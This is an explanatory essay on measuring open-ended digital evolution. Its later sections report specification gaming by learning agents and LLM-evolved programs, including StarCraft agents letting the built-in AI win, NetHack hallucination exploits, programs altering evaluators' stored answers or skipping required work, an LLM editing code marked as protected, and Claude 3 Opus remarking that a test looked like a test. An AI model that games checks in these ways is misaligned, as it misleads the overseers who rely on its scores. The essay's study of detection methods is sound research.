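Activity statistics would have been little help to Sims, because a lineage of towers that fall over can persist longer than chance predicts, just as a lineage of walkers can. Ofria's experiment is a harder case, because the selection for robustness to mutation that he was studying also makes some genotypes persist longer than chance predicts. Activity would therefore have been positive whether or not organisms were getting past his test.

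### The MODES measures

By 2019 researchers had added further classes, and it was clear that a system could reach the highest ones without doing anything interesting. Suppose selection preserves one genotype forever in a population that always has 50 genotypes. That genotype gains one unit of activity per time step, so it alone raises the average activity by 1/50 of a unit per step, without limit. Alastair Channon suggested using the median instead, which helps unless selection preserves more than half of the genotypes.

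In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues proposed four separate measures that researchers could compare across experiments, instead of trying to sort systems into open-ended and not open-ended. They also replaced the neutral run, which is hard to build because the programmer has to find every point where selection acts.

Dolson's team used a persistence filter instead. The program labels every organism at some moment, and offspring inherit the labels for *t* generations. Only organisms that still have descendants at the end are counted. This removes harmful mutants, which soon die out, but some neutral ones survive by chance. A larger *t* removes more of them, and they usually set *t* equal to the population size.

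A further step discards the parts of a genome that do nothing. The program disables each site in turn and keeps only the sites whose loss lowers fitness. Two genomes that differ only in junk then count as the same component. The four measures are:

- Change: how many persistent components were absent from the previous snapshot.
- Novelty: how many have never appeared in any earlier snapshot.
- Complexity: the largest number of working sites in any persistent component.
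- Ecology: how varied and evenly balanced the persistent components are, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each component's share.

Suppose the first snapshot contains components A and B, the second A and C, and the third B and C. The second snapshot scores 1 for change and 1 for novelty because C is new. The third scores 1 for change because B has returned, but 0 for novelty. Two equally common components give an ecology score of 1, while a 90–10 split gives about 0.47.

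Dolson's team tested the measures on strings of 20 binary digits, in which each digit's contribution to fitness also depends on three neighbors. By the end, all but one of the standard runs had stopped producing novelty. When similar strings lowered each other's fitness, the populations kept changing but produced no more novelty than before. They were apparently cycling through old genomes, which an observer could easily mistake for progress.

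In Avida, complexity rose, fell and leveled off when organisms were rewarded only for copying themselves efficiently. When they could also earn processor time for performing logic functions, complexity kept rising. Novelty declined slowly. The test was meant to check whether the measures agreed with what researchers already knew about the two systems, and they did. This doesn't show that the measures can reveal something nobody suspects.

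Tracking novelty, program length, working sites, scores and complexity would probably have revealed some of the historical cases. When Clune's populations evolved to stop mutating, novelty would have fallen to zero. Bloated programs would have grown longer without gaining working sites. Ellefsen's networks, which ignored what they were eating, would have had high scores and very low complexity.

As in the EQU experiment, disabling one instruction at a time misses redundant code, so Misevic's genomes could have appeared to lose complexity when they doubled. Dolson and colleagues warn that testing one site at a time can make fragile genomes seem more complex than robust ones. They suggest testing pairs of sites where possible, because testing every combination would take too much computing time.

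### From a picture of a car to novelty search

A high novelty score indicates that new components have appeared, but not whether any of them is worth looking at. Lehman and colleagues report that Kenneth Stanley came to a different approach, novelty search, after an alien face he was breeding on the image-breeding website Picbreeder unexpectedly turned into a car.

Stanley found the car by choosing images that interested him. Somebody who set out to breed a car would have rejected the alien face it came from, because the face looked nothing like a car. Stanley and Joel Lehman turned this idea into an algorithm, first published in 2008, that has no target and selects candidates for being different from earlier ones.

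The algorithm describes each candidate by a few measured features of what it does, called a behavior descriptor. It keeps an archive of past descriptors and calculates novelty as the average distance to the *k* nearest ones:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₖ*) / *k*

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends. The method selected robots whose final positions differed from those of other robots, and gave no credit for getting closer to the exit. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting robots for finishing near the exit solved it in only 3 of 40, because the robots that scored best were stuck behind a wall close to the exit.

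Novelty search can also expose simulator faults. A robot that slipped through a wall because of a bug would probably end up somewhere new, and the algorithm would breed from it even if the bug didn't help it reach the exit. But a robot that reached a familiar place in a bizarre way would not count as new, because the descriptor records only where it stopped.

### MAP-Elites and the robot that walked on its elbows

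An experimenter who wants candidates that are both varied and good can use MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune developed. It divides the possible descriptors into cells and keeps the best candidate found for each cell:

1. Test a candidate and measure both its score and its descriptor.
2. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
3. Store the candidate there if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant.
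4. Pick a stored candidate at random, mutate a copy, and repeat.

A slow, strange walker survives if no better walker has the same descriptor. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would replace it with faster, more conventional ones.

Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret used MAP-Elites in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) to find gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation. They wanted the robot to recover from damage within two minutes by choosing among these gaits. The algorithm grouped gaits by the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, at five levels from 0 to 100 percent, which gave 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. It kept the fastest gait found for each cell and filled roughly 13,000 cells.

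One cell was for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet ever touched the ground. Lehman and colleagues write that the team thought this was impossible, but the algorithm filled the cell. A video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

Another group used MAP-Elites to collect many ways for a robot arm to move a small box. The researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm reached many more positions than they expected. It hit the box in just the right way to force the gripper open, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

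In both experiments, the researchers could compare the map with what they already expected. This suggests a simple precaution. Before a run starts, researchers can list the cells they expect to stay empty, and a program can then report any that fill up.

Such a map can reveal surprises only in the features that researchers chose to measure. If Cully's team had sorted gaits by step rate and stride length instead of foot contact, the elbow-walker would have been one more entry among thousands. A map of foot contact also can't distinguish a robot that steps properly from one that gains energy from a fault in the simulated floor, if their feet touch the ground equally often.

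Several earlier exploits would have been easy to catch with the right features. Sims's towers would have been moving fast without taking a step, and the robots in NERO would have been higher than the floor allowed. Ofria could have measured how fast each organism copied itself in the test and in the main environment. The two speeds should roughly agree, so an organism with zero in one and a high rate in the other would have landed in a cell that he expected to stay empty. But he would have had to suspect the test already to think of measuring both.

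Measuring everything isn't practical either. Adding body height and tilt to the six foot measurements, at five levels each, would increase the map from 15,625 cells to 390,625. For Layzell's radio, the relevant feature would have been whether a PC was running nearby, which isn't a property of the circuit.

### Learning the features instead of choosing them

A program can reduce this dependence by learning its own features from the data. Much of the evidence for this comes from Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life developed by Bert Chan. Each point on a grid has a value between 0 and 1, which changes according to the values around it. Some settings produce soft-edged shapes that hold together and glide like microscopic animals. Chan catalogued more than 400 kinds and found many of them by adjusting settings and looking at the results.

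Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer automated the search in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2020). They trained a neural network called an autoencoder to compress each final pattern into a few numbers and then redraw the pattern from them. Those numbers served as the descriptor. The search repeated these steps:

1. Choose a random point in the space of compressed patterns as a goal.
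2. Find the earlier run whose pattern came closest to it.
3. Change that run's settings slightly and run Lenia again.
4. Add the result to the history, and retrain the autoencoder from time to time.

In 5,000 runs, the method found a wider variety of patterns than the same number of runs with randomly chosen settings. It also did as well as a version whose autoencoder had learned from patterns that experts had picked by hand. This is good evidence that a program can find varied patterns without a person's list of features, at least in Lenia.

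In a follow-up from the same group, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) found that any single set of features, whether hand-made or learned, biased the search towards one kind of variety, which was unlikely to be the kind a particular user cared about. Their improved system learned a branching set of autoencoders and used a small amount of human feedback to choose among them. The user no longer had to define the features but still had to say which patterns were interesting.

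An autoencoder also tends to lose fine detail because it redraws each picture from only a few numbers. In the first study it received only the final pattern of each run, so a gliding shape would have been hard to tell from an identical stationary one. Among the historical cases, Krčah's motionless towers and his jumpers might look different from each other in a still picture, but the twitching of Sims's swimmers would not be visible.

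### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray started Tierra with a self-copying program he had written by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Their simulation has no fitness function. It repeatedly joins two randomly chosen strings, runs the result as a program that can overwrite itself, and splits it in two again. In about 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds, where a round gives each string roughly one interaction.

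The researchers couldn't read all 131,072 strings after every round, so they tracked one number. They calculated it by taking the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the different byte values occur, and subtracting the bits per byte left after a standard program compressed all the strings together.

| Contents of memory | Entropy (bits per byte) | After compression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
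| Random bytes | 8 | about 8 | about 0 |
| All zeros | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Copies of one program with 64 different bytes | 6 | about 0 | about 6 |

The difference stays near zero in a random soup and jumps when one complicated string has made many copies of itself. Unlike with a list of features, the researchers don't need to know in advance what the self-copier will look like. A person still has to read the code to confirm what happened, because a program that merely filled memory with a repeated phrase would also raise the difference.

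The same measure is good at detecting the first self-copier but poor at detecting a change in what self-copiers do, so it would have been almost useless for finding Tierra's parasites. Ray's ancestor filled the memory with copies of itself within minutes, so the value would have been high before the first parasite appeared. It would have changed little when parasites replaced some of the hosts, because one set of copies was replacing another.

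### Searching with vision-language models

Kumar, Lu, Stanley and colleagues used a much broader learned representation, CLIP, in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024). CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, converts images and text into points in the same space, so that a picture of a caterpillar lies near the word "caterpillar". The researchers used it to search Lenia, flocking simulations and other artificial life systems for either worlds that match a written description, worlds that keep producing images unlike their earlier ones, or a set of worlds that differ as much as possible from each other.

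"Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models" applied its search for continuing novelty to every simple relative of the Game of Life. In these worlds a cell has between zero and eight living neighbors, and for each of the nine counts the rule specifies whether a dead cell comes to life and whether a living one survives. Those 18 yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. The Game of Life, which John Conway had found by hand half a century earlier, ranked in the top 5 percent. This is encouraging because the search used no information about which rule people find interesting.

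The strongest reply to the complaint about chosen features is that a model trained on so many pictures has already learned most of the visual differences people care about. Kumar's team compared CLIP with a measure based on raw pixels and judged by eye that CLIP produced much more varied collections. But a model trained on pictures that people chose to post and caption may miss the same things people overlook.

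CLIP would probably have flagged some of the exploits that were obvious on screen. A description such as "a creature walking" should be a poor match for Sims's fallen towers, and robots standing on top of a wall look different from robots going around it. But CLIP compares still images, so it could miss a swimmer that twitches. It would also be no use for Ofria's copying rates or GenProg's patches, which aren't images. Checking the patches requires something that can read code, and researchers have since begun to use language models for this.

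*Flow-Lenia (2025)* returns to the idea of evolutionary activity, using a version of Lenia in which the total amount of matter stays constant and different shapes can carry different rules. One measure counts the mass that follows each set of rules for as long as that set survives. The other counts a set of rules only when its share of the population is growing, so a set that merely persists can't raise the score forever.

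In a related 2025 study, Michel and colleagues used evolutionary activity and measures of complexity to define goals for an automated search of whole Flow-Lenia worlds. The search found more varied worlds than random sampling did. The researchers also built an interactive tool for exploring the results.

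## The same pattern in reinforcement learning and language-model evolution, 2018 to 2026

Reinforcement learning produces many of the same surprises as digital evolution, although nothing in it reproduces. An agent, usually a neural network, tries actions in an environment such as a game and receives a number called the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward has the same weakness as a fitness function because it reflects only what somebody thought to measure.

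In August 2026 Dharna and colleagues published a sequel to the 2018 collection, and most of the sequel is about such systems. Sixteen of its 26 anecdotes are new accounts from the researchers themselves, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Lehman and Clune, who helped organize the first collection, co-wrote the sequel, as did Krakovna, who published the list of specification gaming. The three lists are therefore not independent. The sequel also retells the story of Layzell's radio.

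The collection includes only behaviors that appeared while researchers were working on something else. This mostly excludes staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail somebody. The collection is therefore a good record of accidents, but it can't show whether deliberate tests would have found the same behaviors sooner. Like its predecessor, it also leaves out projects in which nothing odd happened.

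### StarCraft agents that let the game play for them

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, released in 2019, is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the reward kept rising in early experiments, so his team thought the agents were learning to fight.

The team watched the battles and found that the agents were running out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft II's built-in computer player took over and was good enough to win. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take control.

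A log of who gave the orders would have revealed this, since the agents' orders would have stopped soon after each battle began. No adjustment to the reward would have revealed it, because the wins were real.

In another version of the task, the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it earns 150 points, but draining its shield ten times earns 500. Plotting reward and victories together could have revealed the problem, because reward would have risen without a matching rise in victories, whereas in Foerster's case both would have risen.

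Human observers are not always reliable either. In a 2017 experiment, people judged video clips of a robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth.

### Hide-and-seek exploits that appeared late

Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable walls, boxes and ramps in a physics simulator. The first version had no outer boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

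The teams then developed the kind of tactics the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. The seekers later learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the game.

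Dharna and colleagues don't say how Baker's team noticed these exploits. Running away forever would have been easy to spot from the scores, because the hiders won every game. Box-riding would have been harder to spot, because a legitimate new tactic could also have raised the seekers' score suddenly. Someone who inspected the agents only once, while they were still building barricades, would not have seen it.

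### A loophole that weaker algorithms had missed

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a common test for learning agents. One task is to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with extra rewards based on a language model's judgment of what looks like progress in the game. The agent found the Oracle 40 percent of the time, where earlier methods had often failed.

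The researchers then examined the recorded games and found that the agent had spent them on the first level, hunting a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one causes hallucinations, during which the game displays every monster as a random kind that changes at each step. Sooner or later, a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, which counted as success because the software checked only for the Oracle's symbol.

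Waiting works well under these rules. If there were 400 possible disguises and the agent stood next to one monster, its chance of seeing the Oracle at each step would be 1 in 400. Its chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in 300 steps would be 1 − (399/400)³⁰⁰, or about 53 percent.

None of the algorithms previously tested on this task had found the loophole. Klissarov's team suspected that the extra rewards led their agent to explore more of the game and so encounter its rarer rules. If they are right, many runs of weak algorithms without an exploit are little evidence that a stronger algorithm won't find one. Three hundred independent runs without an exploit would put the exploit rate below about 1 percent, but only for the algorithm used in those runs.

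### A language model that remarked on its test

In March 2024 Alex Albert of Anthropic described an odd answer from the company's language model Claude 3 Opus. Testers had hidden one sentence in a large collection of unrelated documents and asked a question that only that sentence could answer. Claude found the sentence, which was about pizza toppings, and added that the sentence seemed out of place and might be a joke or a test of whether Claude was paying attention.

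Dharna and colleagues compare this with Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves in his test environment. The comparison supports the warning that a system may behave differently in a test than elsewhere. Albert concluded that the industry needed more realistic tests, which is close to Ofria's solution of measuring copying rates where the organisms lived.

The two cases are otherwise nearly opposite. Claude commented on the test but still answered the question correctly, and Dharna and colleagues accept that such a comment isn't an exploit. The organisms did behave differently in the test. But Ofria's filter had merely preserved code that stalled on certain numbers, so Dharna and colleagues go too far in crediting the organisms with an "understanding of the test".

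Anyone who read Claude's answer could see the remark, whereas Ofria had to trace why copying rates were rising. But an automatic scorer that checked only for the right toppings would have marked the answer correct regardless of the remark. Reading a model's output also does not always reveal such behavior, because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, a neural network can do calculations that never appear in the text it produces.

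### Evolution in which a language model writes the mutations

Language models have also become part of digital evolution itself. In older systems such as GenProg, mutation copied or deleted pieces of code without regard to their meaning. A language model can instead read a program and write a sensible variation on it. A typical system works as follows:

1. It picks one or more programs from an archive, usually favoring those with high scores.
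2. It puts them into a prompt, along with a description of the task, and asks the language model for an improved version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The system adds the program to the archive, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, did this with single functions. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The evolved function gave every point a priority, and ordinary code used the priorities to build a set and check its validity. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, extended the method to whole codebases. OpenEvolve is an open-source version by other developers.

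Part of the cap set result came from reading the evolved code, which revealed a symmetry that the scores alone would not have shown. The researchers noticed that some high-scoring functions treated certain positions in a point's coordinates as interchangeable, then checked the resulting sets and found the same symmetry. When they restricted the search to symmetric sets, it quickly found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years.

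### Why a program has more to exploit

An evolved list of gait settings can affect its score only through the simulated robot. An evolved program runs on a real computer, often alongside the code that judges it, and may be able to interfere with that code. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that this kind of search seems particularly prone to reward hacking. That is his impression rather than a measurement, but he had seen several kinds of exploit:

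- Some programs changed data that the evaluator relied on. One located the stored correct answer in memory and altered it to make it easier to match.
- Some returned a type of value that the scoring code wasn't written for, such as a complex number instead of an ordinary decimal.
- Some returned a degenerate result that triggered a special case in the scoring formula, such as a list in which every number was the same.

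Altering the stored answer is much like what the GenProg program did when it deleted the files of correct output. But GenProg could only rearrange existing code, while a language model can write new code and has learned from a great deal of human code how such software usually works. Novikov's team saw programs guess the names of functions in the libraries available to them.

Preventing the program from editing the evaluator does not remove the problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician using AlphaEvolve describes a program that created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function, but the function presumably used the length that the program's list returned.

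### Winning programs that had skipped the work

Some exploits are much simpler and look like ordinary programming mistakes. A language model stores intermediate results for every token, or piece of a word, in its prompt. This KV cache takes up a lot of memory. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which tokens to discard. They scored each rule by how well the model could still answer questions about the prompt.

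In two of four runs, the winning rule scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88 percent of the tokens. The model scored 95.7 when it discarded nothing. The researchers found the similarity suspicious, inspected the tokens, and discovered that both rules were keeping all of them. A mutation had removed the code that selected the top 12 percent, so the program sorted the tokens by importance and then returned the whole list.

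With the cut restored, the two winning rules scored 68.2 and 27.0. Neither improved on the best existing human-designed method, which scored 70.6 in the same test. Poudel's team was lucky that the exploit produced such a recognizable number, because a rule that kept half the tokens instead of 12 percent might have scored a little lower and been mistaken for a breakthrough.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, looked for such programs more systematically. They examined 600 logged runs, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) and five tasks. Each run produced 200 programs. For comparison, they asked the language model for 8,000 programs per task without showing it any earlier ones.

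One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they would be processed quickly. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three, and the scorer accepted it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. Measuring variety by comparing the programs' text would have counted these 69 as different solutions.

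The table shows what each scorer accepted. The last column gives the ratio of evolution's best score to the best score from independent programs, with both methods given the same number of tokens.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed | Effect of removing the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 scheduled | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
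| Broadcasting data | no data sent | 2 of 113 | under 0.1 percent |
| Broadcasting data | a false transfer price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| Serving a language model | 2 percent of requests answered | 22 of 120 | none, because a check excluded these programs before the comparison |
| Packing circles | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |

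The top program used the scheduling exploit in only 3 of 120 runs, but researchers usually report the best program from many runs. At that 2.5 percent rate, the chance that the top program uses the exploit in at least one of 40 runs is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64 percent. Here the exploit affected two of the three methods. Without it, OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX, which had not used it, moved from last place to first with 1.04.

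After the audit, evolution beat independent programs by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. It won by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The auditors ran these experiments themselves with one small model, gpt-5-mini, so the results show how a false fivefold gain can arise but are not evidence that anyone had published one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the auditors found no scheduling exploits, and evolution led by an average of 30 percent on the three practical tasks.

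### What rules, reruns and hidden tests can catch

Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator so that a rule for discarding tokens must return exactly the permitted number of distinct, valid positions. The evaluator rejects any other output instead of scoring it. This stops the exploit completely and adds almost no overhead, but it works only because the researchers knew what to check.

The circle-packing and Heilbronn evaluators in the audit already checked finished arrangements in a similar way and accepted no invalid ones. Such checks are easier in geometry, where the requirements are few and a program can test them all, than for a database schedule or a repaired copy of PHP, which can be wrong in many more ways.

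Rerunning a program can supply a check that the original evaluator left out. Oved and colleagues reran only the candidates that would have beaten the best valid program so far, about six per run instead of 200, and counted how much of the job each had done. This caught the schedules of three transactions and the broadcasts that sent no data, but not the false prices. The simulator calculated the price from information the program supplied, so it produced the same wrong price every time. Only a comparison with the real network exposed these programs. Seven of the 120 winning broadcast programs could not be rerun at all.

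Held-out tests, which the search has not used, are meant to catch programs that work only on the examples used to select them. They did not catch the faulty cache rules. The search used only a fraction of the benchmark, but the faulty rules scored 95.6 on the full benchmark as well. A rule that discards nothing will do well on almost any question, because the model still has the whole prompt.

Another precaution is to restrict which parts of a program the language model may edit. Poudel's team tried this in a later run of 1,500 rounds, using comments in the file to mark the code that chose the tokens as off limits. The search had found a genuine rule that scored 90.7 by round 1,073, but by round 1,264 it had been replaced by a new winner that again dropped the cut and scored 95.6.

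The language model had edited the protected code. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them. Enforcement would have prevented this exploit but not the earlier two, because the same function was meant to be editable in those runs. The search had also discarded the genuine rule, so the team went back to round 1,073 and reported that result instead.

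### A second model as reviewer

A language model can also read each candidate and judge whether it really solves the problem. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested this on the standard puzzle of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known sum was about 2.635.

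The search was run with a stronger model, gpt-5.2-codex, and a weaker one, gpt-5.1-codex-mini. In some runs, a separate session of the weaker model reviewed the code and excluded suspected exploits from further breeding. This reviewer flagged 16.6 percent of the stronger model's programs when that model could consult a database of earlier attempts, and 7.8 percent when it could not. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs. Without a reviewer, the stronger model's best recorded score was over 10 billion.

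No arrangement of circles could come close to that. The combined area of the circles can't exceed 1, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal, so it can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. An evaluator could reject any higher score without reading the code, and Ishibashi and colleagues excluded scores above 3 when they compared the runs without a reviewer. But an invalid program that reported a score of 2.64 would pass this test and look like a new record.

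Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The count of zero exploits for the weaker model is poor evidence on its own, because the same model acted as reviewer and might have missed its own exploits. The runs without a reviewer are better evidence, since the weaker model's best scores in those runs were all possible. But the conclusion is based on two models, one puzzle and two runs per setting.

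They did not measure the reviewer's error rate, so the percentages are based on its flags, not on confirmed exploits. Even a good reviewer could let an exploit win a long search, because the search keeps whatever scores highest and one missed exploit may be enough. The setting with the most flags had about 92 per run. If a run contained 92 exploits and the reviewer had an independent 95 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of missing at least one would be about 99 percent. With a 99 percent chance of catching each one, it would still be about 60 percent.

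Review made the recorded scores more trustworthy, but it also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs from the same budget. Ishibashi and colleagues write that review improved the model's results, but their table doesn't clearly support this. Once impossible scores are removed, the model's best total without a database was 2.63599, with or without a reviewer. With a database, its best total was slightly lower when it had a reviewer, at 2.63110.

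Comments in a program can also mislead a model that reads it. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The system sorted the puzzles by these labels in an archive like that of MAP-Elites. In one experiment, the first model started adding comments that listed skills the code didn't need, and the second model copied its labels from the comments. The archive filled with simple code that had little to do with its labels, though the puzzles seemed varied. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the second model.

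### How much still depended on people

In the sequel, Dharna and colleagues advise continued distrust of any new measure of success, even after extensive testing. They argue that people can't inspect enough behavior by hand to keep up with more capable systems, and that automatic defenses will have to adapt as new exploits appear. They acknowledge that these defenses can also be gamed, and they don't report a measured detection rate.

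In the recent cases, people still had to notice the problem first. Poudel's team had to suspect that a result of 95.6 was too good to be true, and Oved's team had to realize that a schedule should include all the transactions. A program could then check every candidate for the same problem.

The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study relied on their own judgment in a similar way. Eleven of them ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. Before each experiment, they could have a language model check the setup for kinds of exploits the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the model was good at spotting common exploits, but that others still often emerged during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

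One experiment could generate tens of thousands of programs, many thousands of lines long, so the users seldom judged progress by reading code. They looked at the graph of scores and at pictures of the mathematical objects the programs had built. Many users ran short experiments first, looked for loopholes, corrected the evaluation function and started again before committing to a run of several days.

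Their corrections could create new problems. One user was trying to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but the search stalled because almost every attempt got the same score. The user considered giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that the 99 percent case was "very different from the 100% case". Partial credit gives evolution something to improve, as Layzell's reward for noise did, but it also rewards programs that never cut every edge. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge.

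These mathematicians had an unusual amount of help, including a shared channel where they could ask AlphaEvolve's developers about suspicious results. The developers also ran the study, so they had some stake in its outcome. Several participants published papers on what they had found, so the exploits did not make the tool useless. Bäuerle and colleagues logged all 2,300 experiments and the programs they produced, but don't report how many contained an exploit.
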